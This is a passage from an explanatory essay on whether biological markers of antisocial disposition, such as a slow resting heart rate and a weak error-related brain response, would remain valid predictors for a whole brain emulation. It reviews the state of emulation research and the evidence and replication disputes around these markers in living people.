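# Whether biological markers of antisocial disposition remain valid in an emulated mind

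## Brain emulations, biological markers and what it means for a marker to be valid

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technique for scanning a particular brain in fine detail and running a working model of it on a computer. Nobody has done this with a human brain. A biological marker here means a measurable quantity of the body or brain that correlates with a disposition or later conduct. Researchers have found several markers of antisocial conduct in living people, including a slow resting heart rate and weak activity in one brain region when a person makes an error.

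Suppose that a 40-year-old man volunteers to have his brain scanned and emulated. Before the scan, clinicians record a resting heart rate of 52 beats a minute and find that a region towards the front of his brain responds weakly when he presses the wrong button in a laboratory task. In living people, both readings are modestly associated with more antisocial conduct later on. The man has no criminal record. The scan destroys his brain, and the emulation is ready to run. Somebody with access to both readings must now decide whether to start it, what work to give it and whether to allow copies. The emulation has no heart, and it will live in conditions that no participant in a heart-rate study has experienced, so it is not obvious what, if anything, can be inferred from the readings.

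### Emulation and simulation

The answer depends first on what kind of model the engineers have built. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, separate two kinds. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results. An emulation reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some suitable level of description. In a stricter version, a system has a state x(t) that changes by a rule f under inputs I, and it produces outputs O through a function g:

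x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It also emulates the first if both systems change state by the same rule, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of states. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so two runs will diverge even when the rule is right. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore use a weaker standard, in which the emulation's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise and it behaves as the original might have.

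Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, draw the same distinction, using the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. Similarly, a model trained on the donor's letters might answer politely without containing whatever made him polite, in which case a measurement of his brain would have no bearing on the model. For an emulation, there is at least an argument that the measurement still applies.

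That argument requires an emulation of the donor himself. Sandberg and Bostrom rank a "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and learning, below an individual one, which shows activity characteristic of one particular brain. A species-generic emulation would be human without being the donor, so his readings would provide no special information about it. Even the individual level is a loose standard, since it requires only that the emulation resemble the original brain more than any other brain. A model could meet it and still differ from the donor in how it treats other people. Some participants in the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap thought that reproducing individual properties would require modelling at least the ion channels and voltages of the cell membrane, as well as which neurons fire.

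Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish the definition of an emulation from its fidelity, which is how closely its activity and behaviour match those of its donor. A model can have all the required parts and still match its donor poorly. Their scale for the observable side of fidelity distinguishes four achievements.

| Achievement | Low | Middle | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Simple responses to stimuli | Feedback between neural systems | Complex behaviours |
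| Personality | Basic traits | Scattered traits | Full profile arising from neural dynamics |
| Conditions | Some familiar conditions | All familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
| Learning horizon | Seconds | Days | Years |

The decision about the donor's emulation requires the right-hand column in every row, because an antisocial disposition is part of personality, the emulation's circumstances will be unfamiliar, and the conduct in question may come years after the start. An emulation that does well in one row may not do well in another. For example, it could hold a fluent conversation on its first day, with the donor's vocabulary and jokes, but learn from experience in a way he never would have.

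### How far the work has come

Researchers have complete connectomes, or wiring diagrams at the level of single synapses, only for small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten for the roundworm *C. elegans* and several for the fruit fly, while work on the larval zebrafish continues. In the mouse, the largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece is also about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. An emulation also needs more than wiring. No team has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain simultaneously at single-neuron resolution, and most recordings last minutes or hours.

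Simulations on the scale of a human brain exist, but they are not emulations of anyone. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 project at Fudan University in China that ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. It simulated about five minutes of biological time at 1/120th of natural speed. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* reports a similar plan at Jülich in Germany and includes physicist Thomas Nowotny's comment that a simulation as large as a brain is still not a simulation of the brain. The Asimov Press essay nevertheless presents it as plausible that people alive today will see a human emulation, probably within a few decades.

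The claim that drew the most attention came in March 2026, when Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and feeds, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) makes a much more modest claim. The team joined an existing model of the fly's brain, with about 140,000 simplified neurons, to an existing model of its body. Every 15 milliseconds, the software feeds signals from the virtual senses into the brain model and reads a small set of the neurons that carry commands to the body. Those readings steer movement controllers already trained to imitate a real fly. The engineers chose the link between neurons and movements by hand. The company acknowledges that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

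Independent critics focused on the controllers. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a sharper test, in which Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body, trained the link between them, and got the body to walk. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that his company's system is not a full copy of a fly. On the evidence so far, the critics are right, and Eon's technical account supports them on most points.

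Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body model with built-in skills can hide errors in the brain model that drives it. It argues that a proper test must therefore compare internal activity with the living animal's and look for the individual's memories. This objection applies to human emulations too. If the software around an emulated person similarly corrected his conduct, an observer could watch him behave well for months and learn little about his disposition.

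### Why the donor's disposition matters

Interest in the question comes largely from people who worry about powerful AI and the difficulty of giving an artificial system acceptable values. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) suggests that an emulation would share human values simply because it derives directly from a human brain, and that having emulations early might reduce the danger from AI that does not share those values. The plan works only if such AI does not arrive very soon, a concerted effort can speed emulation up considerably, and the hurry does not create new risks. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, records the hope at a later meeting that emulations would be "aligned by default". At that meeting, Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford argued that a successful emulation would start with the values of a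 biological human, so nobody would have to specify them, but that those values could then drift, depending on the environment.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* objects that partial knowledge of how brains produce intelligence would reach AI developers long before anyone could emulate a person, and would speed up the systems the plan is meant to forestall. The Asimov Press essay's author took up the subject for safety reasons but is now less sure of them because AI has advanced so quickly.

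Another gap in the plan concerns the donor. An emulation would inherit one person's values rather than humanity's, and people differ a great deal in how readily they harm others. If the technique worked, a cruel or callous donor would yield a cruel or callous emulation. The economist Robin Hanson told the 2023 workshop that he expects most emulations to be copies of the most productive humans, so a few donors' characters could be copied many times. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* adds that digital people would not age or die, which could fix their values for a very long time. Anyone who wants to use emulations as a safer kind of AI therefore needs a way to choose donors, and existing biological markers are an obvious candidate.

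### Disposition, marker and outcome

An antisocial disposition, a marker and an outcome are easy to confuse. The disposition is a lasting tendency to harm others or violate their rights when circumstances allow, and nobody observes it directly. A marker is a quantity such as the donor's heart rate of 52 beats a minute. An outcome is the conduct that a marker is meant to predict, as a study records it, such as an arrest, a conviction or a teacher's rating of aggression.

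A slow heart rate, an antisocial disposition and an arrest record can each occur without the others. A man's heart may beat slowly because he runs marathons. Another man may have a strong disposition to exploit people but never get the chance, or do it for decades without being arrested. Police may arrest a third who has done nothing. Studies of markers relate a biological measure to a recorded outcome, such as heart rate to arrests, and researchers infer the disposition that links them.

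Predictive validity is how closely a marker measured now is related to a later outcome. It is specific to an outcome, a population and a period, so calling resting heart rate "valid" without naming all three is incomplete. All three change for the donor's emulation, because police cannot arrest it in the usual way, it is not a living man, and its years may not be calendar years.

### Correlation, AUC and calibration

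Researchers measure validity in several ways, and a marker can do well on one measure and badly on another. In an invented example, ten men receive predicted probabilities of offending within five years: 80, 70, 60, 50, 40, 30, 30, 20, 10 and 10 per cent. Only the men at 80 and 60 per cent go on to offend.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. If an offence counts as 1 and no offence as 0, the correlation between prediction and outcome is about 0.65.

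The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen offender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-offender. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Two offenders and eight non-offenders make 16 pairs. The offender scores higher in every pair except the one that matches the offender at 60 per cent with the non-offender at 70 per cent, so the AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94.

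Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates. The ten probabilities add up to 4, so the expected number of offenders was four, but there were two. Halving every probability corrects the total without changing the order of the men.

| Predictor | Correlation | AUC | Offenders expected | Offenders observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.65 | 0.94 | 4 | 2 |
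| Every probability halved | 0.65 | 0.94 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 per cent for everyone | Undefined | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |

The original predictor ranks the men very well, but its probabilities are twice what they should be. Although the last one gives the correct total, it does not distinguish between the men. Full calibration also requires the individual probabilities to match the outcomes. About three in ten of all the people given a 30 per cent probability should offend, for example, and checking that takes hundreds of people. Errors like the one in the first row arise easily when a predictor is used in a new setting. A predictor fitted in a city where police make twice as many arrests for the same conduct would show this pattern.

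Which measure matters depends on the decision. A committee choosing one donor from ten candidates needs a good ranking, and can tolerate probabilities that are too high for every candidate. The person with the donor's file has no other candidates to compare, and needs to know whether the risk is nearer 2 per cent or 20. That requires calibration, which nobody can check for emulations because there is no record of how any emulated person has behaved.

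The first question is whether the old markers transport, meaning whether a relation found between heart rate or error-related activity and the conduct of living people also holds for emulations. The second is whether full state access, the ability to read, save, restore and alter every variable of a running emulation, can yield better predictors than the known biological markers. The answers could differ, since heart rate might lose all its predictive value while something in the emulation's own activity predicted conduct well. Finding such a predictor is a separate problem. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that engineers could build an emulation with little understanding of how its parts produce behaviour, so the person with the file might be able to read every variable in the donor's emulation without knowing which ones bear on how the emulation treats other people.

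## How well biological markers predict antisocial conduct in living people

Each of the donor's two readings, the slow heart rate and the weak brain response to errors, can help predict an emulation's conduct only if it helps predict conduct in living people. The association between a slow heart rate and antisocial conduct in living people is well established but small. Some studies report stronger associations with brain activity and brain structure, but they tested far fewer people, and researchers disagree about whether the results replicate.

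Many of the studies report Cohen's d, which is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the typical spread within a group. If antisocial people's heart rates average 2 beats a minute lower than other people's, and heart rates within each group typically differ from that group's average by 10 beats a minute, d is −0.2. If both groups have bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, a d of 0.2 in either direction corresponds to an AUC of about 0.56, and a d of 0.4 to about 0.61.

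### Resting heart rate

Portnoy and Farrington's 2015 meta-analysis combined 114 studies. According to *Born this way?*, a review of evidence on the origins of psychopathy, it linked antisocial behaviour to a low resting heart rate regardless of participants' age or sex or the study's design. The pooled effect size (d) was −0.20. *Increased cardiac vagal tone in childhood-only, adolescent-only, and persistently antisocial teenagers* (Raine, Brodrick and colleagues, 2024) gives −0.17 for the most recent meta-analysis, and another meta-analysis found an effect as large as −0.44. At −0.20, resting heart rate would account for roughly 1 per cent of the variation in antisocial behaviour between people.

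The largest single study comes from Sweden, where military service was compulsory for men and conscripts had a medical examination at about 18. Latvala, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues (2015), in *A Longitudinal Study of Resting Heart Rate and Violent Criminality*, linked the heart rates of 710,264 conscripts to their criminal records over an average of 18 years. Men with 60 beats a minute or fewer had a 39 per cent higher hazard of a violent conviction than men in the fastest fifth, and a 25 per cent higher hazard of a non-violent one. The hazard is the rate of first convictions among men not yet convicted. Physical fitness also lowers resting heart rate, but adjusting for it in the 572,610 men with exercise-test results did not weaken the association.

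The 39 per cent increase compares the fifth of men with the slowest heart rates to the fifth with the fastest and leaves out the three-fifths in between, so it overstates how useful heart rate is as a predictor. If the risk changes steadily with heart rate, the figure corresponds to a d of only about 0.12 and an AUC of about 0.53. If, hypothetically, 5 per cent of the fastest group eventually had a violent conviction, about 7 per cent of the slowest group would. CBS News' *Low resting heart rate tied to criminal behavior in men* quotes Latvala as saying, when the study came out, that the vast majority of men with low heart rates commit no crimes.

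The evidence for women is weaker. Oskarsson, Andersson and colleagues (2024), in *Lower autonomic arousal as a risk factor for criminal offending*, studied 12,499 Swedish women who had volunteered for conscription. The fifth with the lowest heart rates had a hazard of conviction 1.35 times that of the fifth with the highest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.04 to 1.76), and the estimated shares with any conviction were 8.1 and 6.6 per cent. However, a joint test across all five groups gave a p-value of 0.12, which is compatible with no relation. Only 84 women had a violent conviction, too few to say much about violence. The follow-up also started at age 15, nearly four years before the average medical examination, so some convictions came before the heart rate measurement. Counting only later convictions hardly changed the estimates, but it excluded more than half of the convicted women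 and widened the confidence interval to include no effect.

Murray, Hallal and colleagues (2016), in *Low resting heart rate is associated with violence in late adolescence*, avoided the Swedish work's reliance on convictions. They followed children born in 1993 in Pelotas, southern Brazil, and counted an offence if the participant either admitted it in a confidential questionnaire or had a criminal record. Among boys whose resting heart rate at 15 was in the lowest quarter, 34 per cent had committed a violent offence at 18, compared with 20 per cent in the highest quarter. After adjustment for family background, smoking, exercise and other factors, the odds of violence were 1.9 times as high in the lowest quarter as in the highest. Although the definition of violence included carrying a weapon, about two-thirds of the boys in the lowest quarter had no violent offence. For girls, heart rate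 at 11 or 15 did not predict crime.

Some of the larger effects in the literature are associations with past behaviour, not predictions. Raine and colleagues grouped 284 Pittsburgh boys by reports of their behaviour from age 7 to 16, then compared their heart rates, which had been recorded towards the end of that period. The antisocial groups had lower heart rates than the controls (average d about −0.4). But in this sample, boys whose bad behaviour had declined after age 11 had heart rates about as low as boys whose behaviour was still getting worse.

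A slow heart is also associated with accidental injury and dangerous activities. Among the Swedish men, the hazard of an unintentional injury was 39 per cent higher in the group with the slowest hearts, the same increase as for violent convictions. Oskarsson and colleagues found that female conscripts had fewer convictions than other Swedish women but 41 per cent more unintentional injuries, and they cite earlier work that found slow hearts among skydivers and bomb disposal workers. Murray and colleagues reply, in effect, that the marker is more specific than this suggests, because conduct disorder is the only psychiatric condition that goes with a slow heart, and several others go with a faster one. Both could be true if slow hearts accompany a taste or tolerance for risk. Somebody deciding whether to start the donor's emulation would still be unable to tell from his heart rate whether he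 was more likely to commit crimes or to take lawful risks.

The donor's heart rate of 52 beats a minute would put him in the slowest fifth of the Swedish men, but they were measured at about 18, and he is 40. Offending peaks in adolescence, and he has passed that age without a criminal record. So even before the scan, the published figures probably overstate how much his heart rate helps predict antisocial conduct.

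### Skin conductance and early fear conditioning

Arousal makes people sweat, which changes how well their skin conducts a weak electric current, so electrodes on the hand can record small changes in arousal. *Born this way?* describes a meta-analysis of 95 studies by the psychologist Michael Lorber, which found that psychopathy was associated with low skin conductance, both at rest and during tasks. Another meta-analysis, of 66 studies, found that skin conductance during tasks differed between children and adolescents with conduct problems and other young people. The most recent meta-analysis, *Heart rate and skin conductance associations with physical aggression*, covers 101 studies and 769 effect sizes across a range of bodily measures. The effects varied widely, and some were positive while others were negative, so a single figure for skin conductance would be misleading.

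In the best-known prospective study in this area, researchers in Mauritius tested 1,795 three-year-olds for fear conditioning, in which a person learns that a harmless signal precedes something unpleasant. They played one tone followed by an unpleasant noise and another tone without it, and recorded whether the children's skin began to respond more strongly to the first tone. *Association of Poor Childhood Fear Conditioning and Adult Crime* (Gao et al., 2010) compared the 137 participants who had a criminal record at 23 with 274 who did not, matched for sex, ethnicity and social adversity. On average, those with a record had shown weaker conditioning twenty years earlier, but this difference between the groups does not establish how many future offenders the test would have identified.

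### Brain activity during errors

The second reading in the donor's file concerns the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline towards the front of the brain. Researchers usually test it with a go/no-go task, in which the participant presses a button whenever a frequent signal appears and must hold back when a rare one appears. Activity in the anterior cingulate normally rises after a mistaken press.

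Aharoni and colleagues scanned 96 male offenders during this task and checked for rearrests within four years of release (*Neuroprediction of future rearrest*, 2013). Men with low anterior cingulate activity had about twice the odds of rearrest of men with high activity, after adjustment for other risk factors. The same team reanalyzed the data the following year and judged the model's discrimination and calibration to be modest to strong, but they did not test it on a new sample.

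Steele, Claus and colleagues (2015), in *Multimodal imaging measures predict rearrest*, added recordings of the brain's electrical activity for 45 of those men. Two electrical signals follow an error, an early one that is largely automatic and a later one more closely tied to noticing the mistake. The later signal and anterior cingulate activity both differed between the men who were rearrested and those who were not. Because the men came from Aharoni's sample, this result extends the earlier finding but does not replicate it.

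Results from other groups are inconsistent. *Neurocognitive predictors of treatment completion and daytime activities at follow-up* reports that two studies of offenders found a normal early signal and a weak later one, while a study of young adults with multiple social and behavioural problems found the reverse. The review *Neurobiological Correlates in Forensic Assessment* says the rearrest finding might aid risk assessment, but only if it is replicated. For now, there is less evidence for the donor's weak error response as a marker than for his heart rate, although the reported effect is larger.

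### Brain structure and psychopathy

Psychopathy is a set of traits that includes callousness, deceit, impulsiveness and repeated rule-breaking. Clinicians often score it with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which has 20 items worth up to two points each. Its Factor 1 items cover interpersonal and emotional traits, such as lack of empathy, and its Factor 2 items cover an impulsive lifestyle and antisocial behaviour.

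*Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (Radecki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026) analysed brain scans of 804 men, taken with a mobile scanner in American prisons. The researchers divided the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, into 360 regions and measured the thickness and surface area of each. Larger surface area was associated with higher factor 1 scores in 103 regions, but with higher factor 2 scores in only three.

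They also fitted a statistical model on about 640 of the men and used it to predict the scores of 160 others, a test that is still uncommon in this field. Surface area explained about 8 per cent of the variation in factor 1 among the new men (confidence interval 2 to 13 per cent), and thickness explained about 6 per cent. Eight per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, which is respectable for a biological measure. Neither measure predicted factor 2, the half of the checklist that deals with antisocial conduct. The model also predicted a personality score rather than later behaviour. The 160 men were new to the model, but they came from the same prison sample as the others, went through the same scanner and received scores from the same research staff.

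| Marker | People studied | Time from measurement to outcome | Outcome | Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting heart rate | 114 pooled studies | Varies; some simultaneous | Antisocial behaviour, variously defined | d = −0.20 |
| Resting heart rate | 710,264 Swedish men | 18 years on average | Violent conviction | Hazard 1.39 times as high, slowest group against fastest |
| Resting heart rate | 12,499 Swedish women | Up to 40 years of records, some preceding measurement | Any conviction | Hazard 1.35 times as high, slowest against fastest; joint test not significant |
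| Resting heart rate at 15 | Males in a Brazilian cohort of 3,618 | 3 years | Violent offence, self-reported or recorded | Odds 1.9 times as high, slowest quarter against fastest |
| Fear conditioning at 3 | 137 offenders and 274 controls | 20 years | Criminal record | Weaker conditioning in offenders |
| Anterior cingulate activity | 96 male offenders | Up to 4 years | Rearrest | Odds about twice as high with low activity |
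| Cortical surface area | 804 imprisoned men, 160 of them held back for testing | None | Psychopathy score, factor 1 | 8 per cent of variation in the held-back men |

### The dispute over replication

*Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reviewed every eligible brain-imaging study of psychopathy in adults that had examined three regions along the midline of the frontal lobe, including the anterior cingulate. Across 77 studies of brain activity and 24 of brain structure, 85.4 per cent of the 1,573 statistical tests found no significant relation. The significant results were in widely scattered locations. Of two earlier meta-analyses, one had linked psychopathy to overactivity in the upper part of this area and the other to underactivity.

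The observed 85.4 per cent of null results is what one might expect from many small studies of a weak effect, or from no effect and some selective reporting. If the true difference had a d of 0.2, as for heart rate, and each study compared 50 psychopathic people with 50 others, about 83 per cent of comparisons would miss it. If there were no difference, about 95 per cent would be null at the usual threshold. Deming and colleagues found slightly fewer nulls in studies with more statistical power, which is some evidence for weak effects. The scatter and the reversals of direction count against any particular region as a stable marker.

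Selective reporting is a concern here. The philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, who co-wrote the 2024 review, describes a related project on brain structure in *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*. He and his colleagues listed 791 effects from 38 studies and found that 64.1 per cent were null. They then read 45 review articles on the subject. On average, only about 9 per cent of the effects that the reviews mentioned were null, and 19 reviews mentioned no null results. Larsen is a party to this dispute and has written a book against the standard view of psychopathy, but the counts are easy for an opponent to check. He suspects that many of the significant results reflect drug use, medication or head injuries.

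Some of these complaints don't apply to the 2026 prison study. Its sample was large, the researchers tested their model on men whom the model had not seen, and the main group difference survived adjustment for substance use. But its results conflict with earlier ones. Earlier pooled work had linked psychopathy to less grey matter, and studies of antisocial people drawn mainly from the general population had found smaller surface area. Radecki and colleagues found larger surface area, and they say that future work will have to reconcile the results. The neuroscientist Kent Kiehl co-wrote this study and both rearrest papers, so confirmation from a separate group would be worth more than another analysis of data from the same programme.

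### Whether scattered findings form one network

One reply to the critics is that they should look at networks of brain regions rather than single regions. Brain regions work together, so the differences that studies find in separate regions might all belong to the same network.

The best evidence that psychopathy involves a common brain network comes from a meta-analysis of 23 functional imaging studies, with 534 psychopathic participants and about as many controls. As critics had argued, the locations where the groups' brain activity differed did not converge on any region, and no exact spot appeared in more than two studies. The researchers then used brain scans from 1,000 healthy people to map the areas that tend to be active at the same time as each study's locations. These maps overlapped much more, with some areas appearing in up to 20 of the 23. The combined network also resembled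 a map of areas connected to 17 brain injuries that had led to antisocial behaviour, with a correlation of 0.50.

That is a striking improvement, but the method makes overlap likely. An area counted as connected to a study's locations if its average link to them had t > 5. With 1,000 people, an average only about 0.16 standard deviations above zero is enough. The studies reported 399 locations, about 17 each, and some brain areas have connections to almost everywhere. Maps built from 17 scattered points might well overlap in those areas regardless of what the points had in common. The researchers used a permutation test to check whether the shared connectivity was greater than chance. A more demanding test would use equally scattered locations, either random or from studies of unrelated conditions, and see whether a different network appeared.

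The researchers also examined studies that related brain activity to the severity of particular psychopathic traits. With only 10 to 12 studies for each group of traits, no network remained statistically significant after strict correction. The small sample means this result is not decisive, but a real network should eventually pass this test as more studies are added.

Even if the network is real, it is not yet a marker. The data on connections came from healthy volunteers, and the method combined increases and decreases in activity. The result therefore shows where published findings lie but gives no individual score that a clinician could use to judge whether the donor's network is normal. The published network's resemblance to the brain-injury map is more interesting, because injuries come before the behaviour they seem to cause, but that map is based on only 17 cases.

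### Accuracy compared with existing risk tools

Courts and clinics already predict reoffending without brain scans, mostly from criminal history and other facts about behaviour. Haveman, Jin and van Dongen (2026), in *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare*, put the accuracy of these predictions at 65 to 75 per cent. They cite higher figures for neuroprediction, which uses brain measurements to forecast behaviour.

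| Method | Reported accuracy | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Existing risk tools | 65–75% | Usual range, not a single test |
| Anterior cingulate activity plus electrical signals | 78% | 45 men from an earlier sample |
| Criminal history, cannabis use and reactive aggression | 68–75% | Baseline for the next row |
| The same with biological measures such as error processing | 72–80% | Gain of about five points |
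| Brain development or regional blood flow | Up to 82% | Highest figure from several studies |

The 78 per cent figure means about 35 correct classifications out of 45. Even if each of the 45 was a fair test, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 64 to 87 per cent, which includes the whole range for existing tools. In a sample this small, a model with several measurements can also fit the peculiarities of the 45 men, and its accuracy usually falls when researchers apply it to others. They can reduce this problem by repeatedly fitting the model without a few of the men and then testing it on them, but this does not show how accurate it would be in another prison or with another scanner.

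Comparing percentages from different studies can also mislead, because accuracy depends on how common the outcome is. In a group where 70 per cent of men return to prison, a rule that predicts return for everyone is 70 per cent accurate but has an AUC of 0.5. The fairest comparison in the list adds biological measures to a model of the same people's histories. Adding them improved prediction by about five percentage points, and most of the predictive power came from prior convictions, cannabis use and aggression.

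Haveman and colleagues name heart rate variability, the fluctuation in the time between heartbeats, among the measures that could improve risk assessment. But a 2024 meta-analysis with 48 effect estimates found no correlation between heart rate variability and reactive aggression.

*Neuroprediction and A.I. in Forensic Psychiatry and Criminal Justice* forecasts that machine learning will soon make brain-based prediction of reoffending available. Better algorithms may well extract more from the scans, but studies would still need new and much larger groups of people. Of the brain models described here, only that of Radecki and colleagues predicted scores for a sizeable held-back group, and it predicted a personality trait rather than conduct. On present evidence, a committee choosing donors would learn more from their past behaviour than from their brains, and the donor's clean record is probably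 more informative than either of his readings.

### What the human studies have in common

These studies all took their measurements from living bodies. The Swedish conscripts lay down for five to ten minutes before their pulse was measured with an arm cuff, and the Brazilian teenagers sat still wearing a wrist monitor. The brain studies also depended on bodies, since a go/no-go error is a hand movement, and the scanner records changes in blood flow and oxygen, from which researchers infer neural activity.

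The participants also led human lives after the measurement. Some spent part of that time in prison, but all aged at the usual rate, needed food and money, and could be injured or punished. Each was a single person who could be in only one place at a time. The prospective studies had follow-up periods of three years to several decades, during which people change jobs, form families and usually become less inclined to commit crimes.

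Most of the outcomes came from police or court records, which omit much harmful conduct. The Pelotas questionnaires recorded some of it, but they too dealt with familiar offences such as assault and robbery. The Swedish study of women ended follow-up at the first conviction, emigration, death or the close of the study, rules that would have removed the donor from the sample on the day of his scan.

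## Why a marker predicts, and what must stay the same for it to keep predicting

The donor's two readings may still have predictive value after his body is gone. A low resting heart rate might predict crime because of what a slow heart does to a person, or because the brain that slows the heart also makes him bold. Removing the heart would end the prediction in the first case but not in the second. Whether a marker still predicts after emulation therefore depends on why it predicted in living people. Researchers have studied this more closely for resting heart rate than for most markers.

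### Four reasons why a marker can predict conduct

A marker may cause the conduct it predicts. Suppose a slow heart left a man feeling flat, and he picked fights to feel more awake. Speeding up his heart would then make him fight less. For the marker to keep predicting, the emulation needs a functional substitute for the slow heart, signals that carry its effects to the brain, and the brain's response to those signals. The donor's 52 beats a minute would be irrelevant to an emulation that received signals from a simulated heart beating 70 times a minute, or received no heart signals.

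The marker and the conduct may instead have a common cause in the brain. If some feature of the man's brain both slowed his heart and made punishment less frightening, speeding up his heart would not change how he behaved. The heart rate in the donor's file would still predict the emulation's conduct without the heart, as long as the emulation kept that brain feature and its link to conduct.

An antisocial life can also produce the marker. Drug use, head injuries and years in prison change the brain and the body, and Larsen suspects that drugs and injuries lie behind many of the brain differences in studies of psychopathy. *A Multivariate Genome-Wide Association Study Reveals Neural Correlates and Common Biological Mechanisms* reports that a genetic liability to externalizing problems, a group of traits that includes substance misuse and risk-taking, appeared to worsen every aspect of physical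 health examined except age at death and inflammatory bowel disease. A marker that results from past conduct predicts future conduct because people tend to keep behaving as they have. A reading taken before the scan would still predict the emulation's conduct if the emulation inherited whatever made the donor live as he did. A new reading from the emulation would not reflect what it had done since the scan, because it can't drink or injure its head unless engineers give it the means.

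Finally, the way researchers find people and record their conduct can create an association. If people with slow hearts were calmer and took less trouble to avoid the police, they might be arrested more often for the same amount of crime, and a slow heart would predict arrests without predicting crime. Journals can also create an association by publishing some results and not others. Karwatowska, Frach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Resting heart rate and antisocial behaviour* that 61 per cent of the studies in a recent meta-analysis had fewer than 100 participants, and that studies with strongly negative associations were more likely to appear in it than studies with null or positive ones. Predictions that arise in these ways depend on the habits of police, researchers and editors, which a scan of the donor's brain would not preserve.

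Several of these reasons can apply at once. The association between heart rate and antisocial conduct is already small, and each reason could account for only part of it.

### Fearlessness and sensation seeking

Psychologists have two main explanations for the low resting heart rates of antisocial people. According to the fearlessness account, a low resting heart rate is a sign that the nervous system reacts weakly to threats. A child who hits a classmate and gets shouted at normally feels some fear, and comes to expect trouble the next time. A child who feels little fear doesn't learn this as well, so he hits again. The weak fear conditioning of future offenders in Mauritius fits this account.

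The sensation-seeking account holds that low arousal is unpleasant, so people whose bodies are under-aroused look for excitement to reach a comfortable level, and fighting or stealing can provide it. Taken literally, this makes the bodily state a cause of the conduct. In a looser version, the brain produces both the slow heart rate and the craving for excitement, and the bodily state plays no part in causing the conduct.

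*Low resting heart rate, sensation seeking and the course of antisocial behaviour* (Hammerton, Heron and colleagues, 2018) tested the account on 4,046 young people in a British birth cohort. The study measured heart rate at 12 and sensation seeking at 14, then asked participants between the ages of 15 and 21 which of eight types of antisocial act they had committed in the past year. At 15, the average was about one type. A heart rate lower by 10 beats a minute was associated with 0.08 more types of act, and sensation seeking accounted for 0.06 of that difference. All the effects shrank after adjustment for sex, weight, exercise, smoking and other factors, mostly because boys have slower heart rates than girls, seek more sensation and behave more antisocially. After adjustment, sensation seeking accounted for a difference of only about 0.01 types of act.

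The study also measured callous and unemotional traits at age 14 and found no relation between them and heart rate. People who worry that an emulation might be cruel worry mainly about callousness, so on this evidence the donor's slow heart rate should not alarm them much. However, mothers rated the callousness, and an earlier meta-analysis found an association between heart rate and psychopathy.

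The order of the measurements doesn't show what causes what, either. A boy who craves excitement at 14 probably craved it at 12, when the researchers took his pulse. Karwatowska and colleagues suggest that sensation seeking might cause both the slow heart rate and the bad behaviour, in which case the emulation could reproduce the behaviour without the heart.

Low heart rate and antisocial behavior could plausibly share a cause in the brain, because the vagus nerve runs from the brainstem to the heart and slows it. In Raine and colleagues' study of Pittsburgh boys, the antisocial groups had lower heart rates and higher vagal tone, meaning that the nerve slowed their hearts more strongly. Their low heart rates may therefore partly reflect a signal from the brain. An accurate emulation would still produce that signal without a heart.

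How researchers record heart rate may matter too. *Physical and mental health in adolescence* used Fitbit wristbands to measure the resting heart rates of about 4,500 adolescents in ABCD, a large American study. Those with more externalizing symptoms, such as aggression and rule-breaking, did not have slower heart rates. Theirs were slightly faster, though not significantly so (p = 0.08). This may be because a medical examination makes most people a little nervous, so a low reading there partly reflects a lack of nervousness, which a wristband worn in everyday life would not detect. But the study also measured current symptoms rather than later violence, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

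### Genes that slow the heart

Mendelian randomisation is a way to test whether a slow heart rate causes antisocial conduct. Nobody can assign heart rates to people at random, but parents pass on a random half of their genes, so some people receive variants that slow the heart slightly and others don't, largely regardless of their upbringing or habits. If a slow heart rate causes antisocial conduct, people with these variants should behave slightly more antisocially on average.

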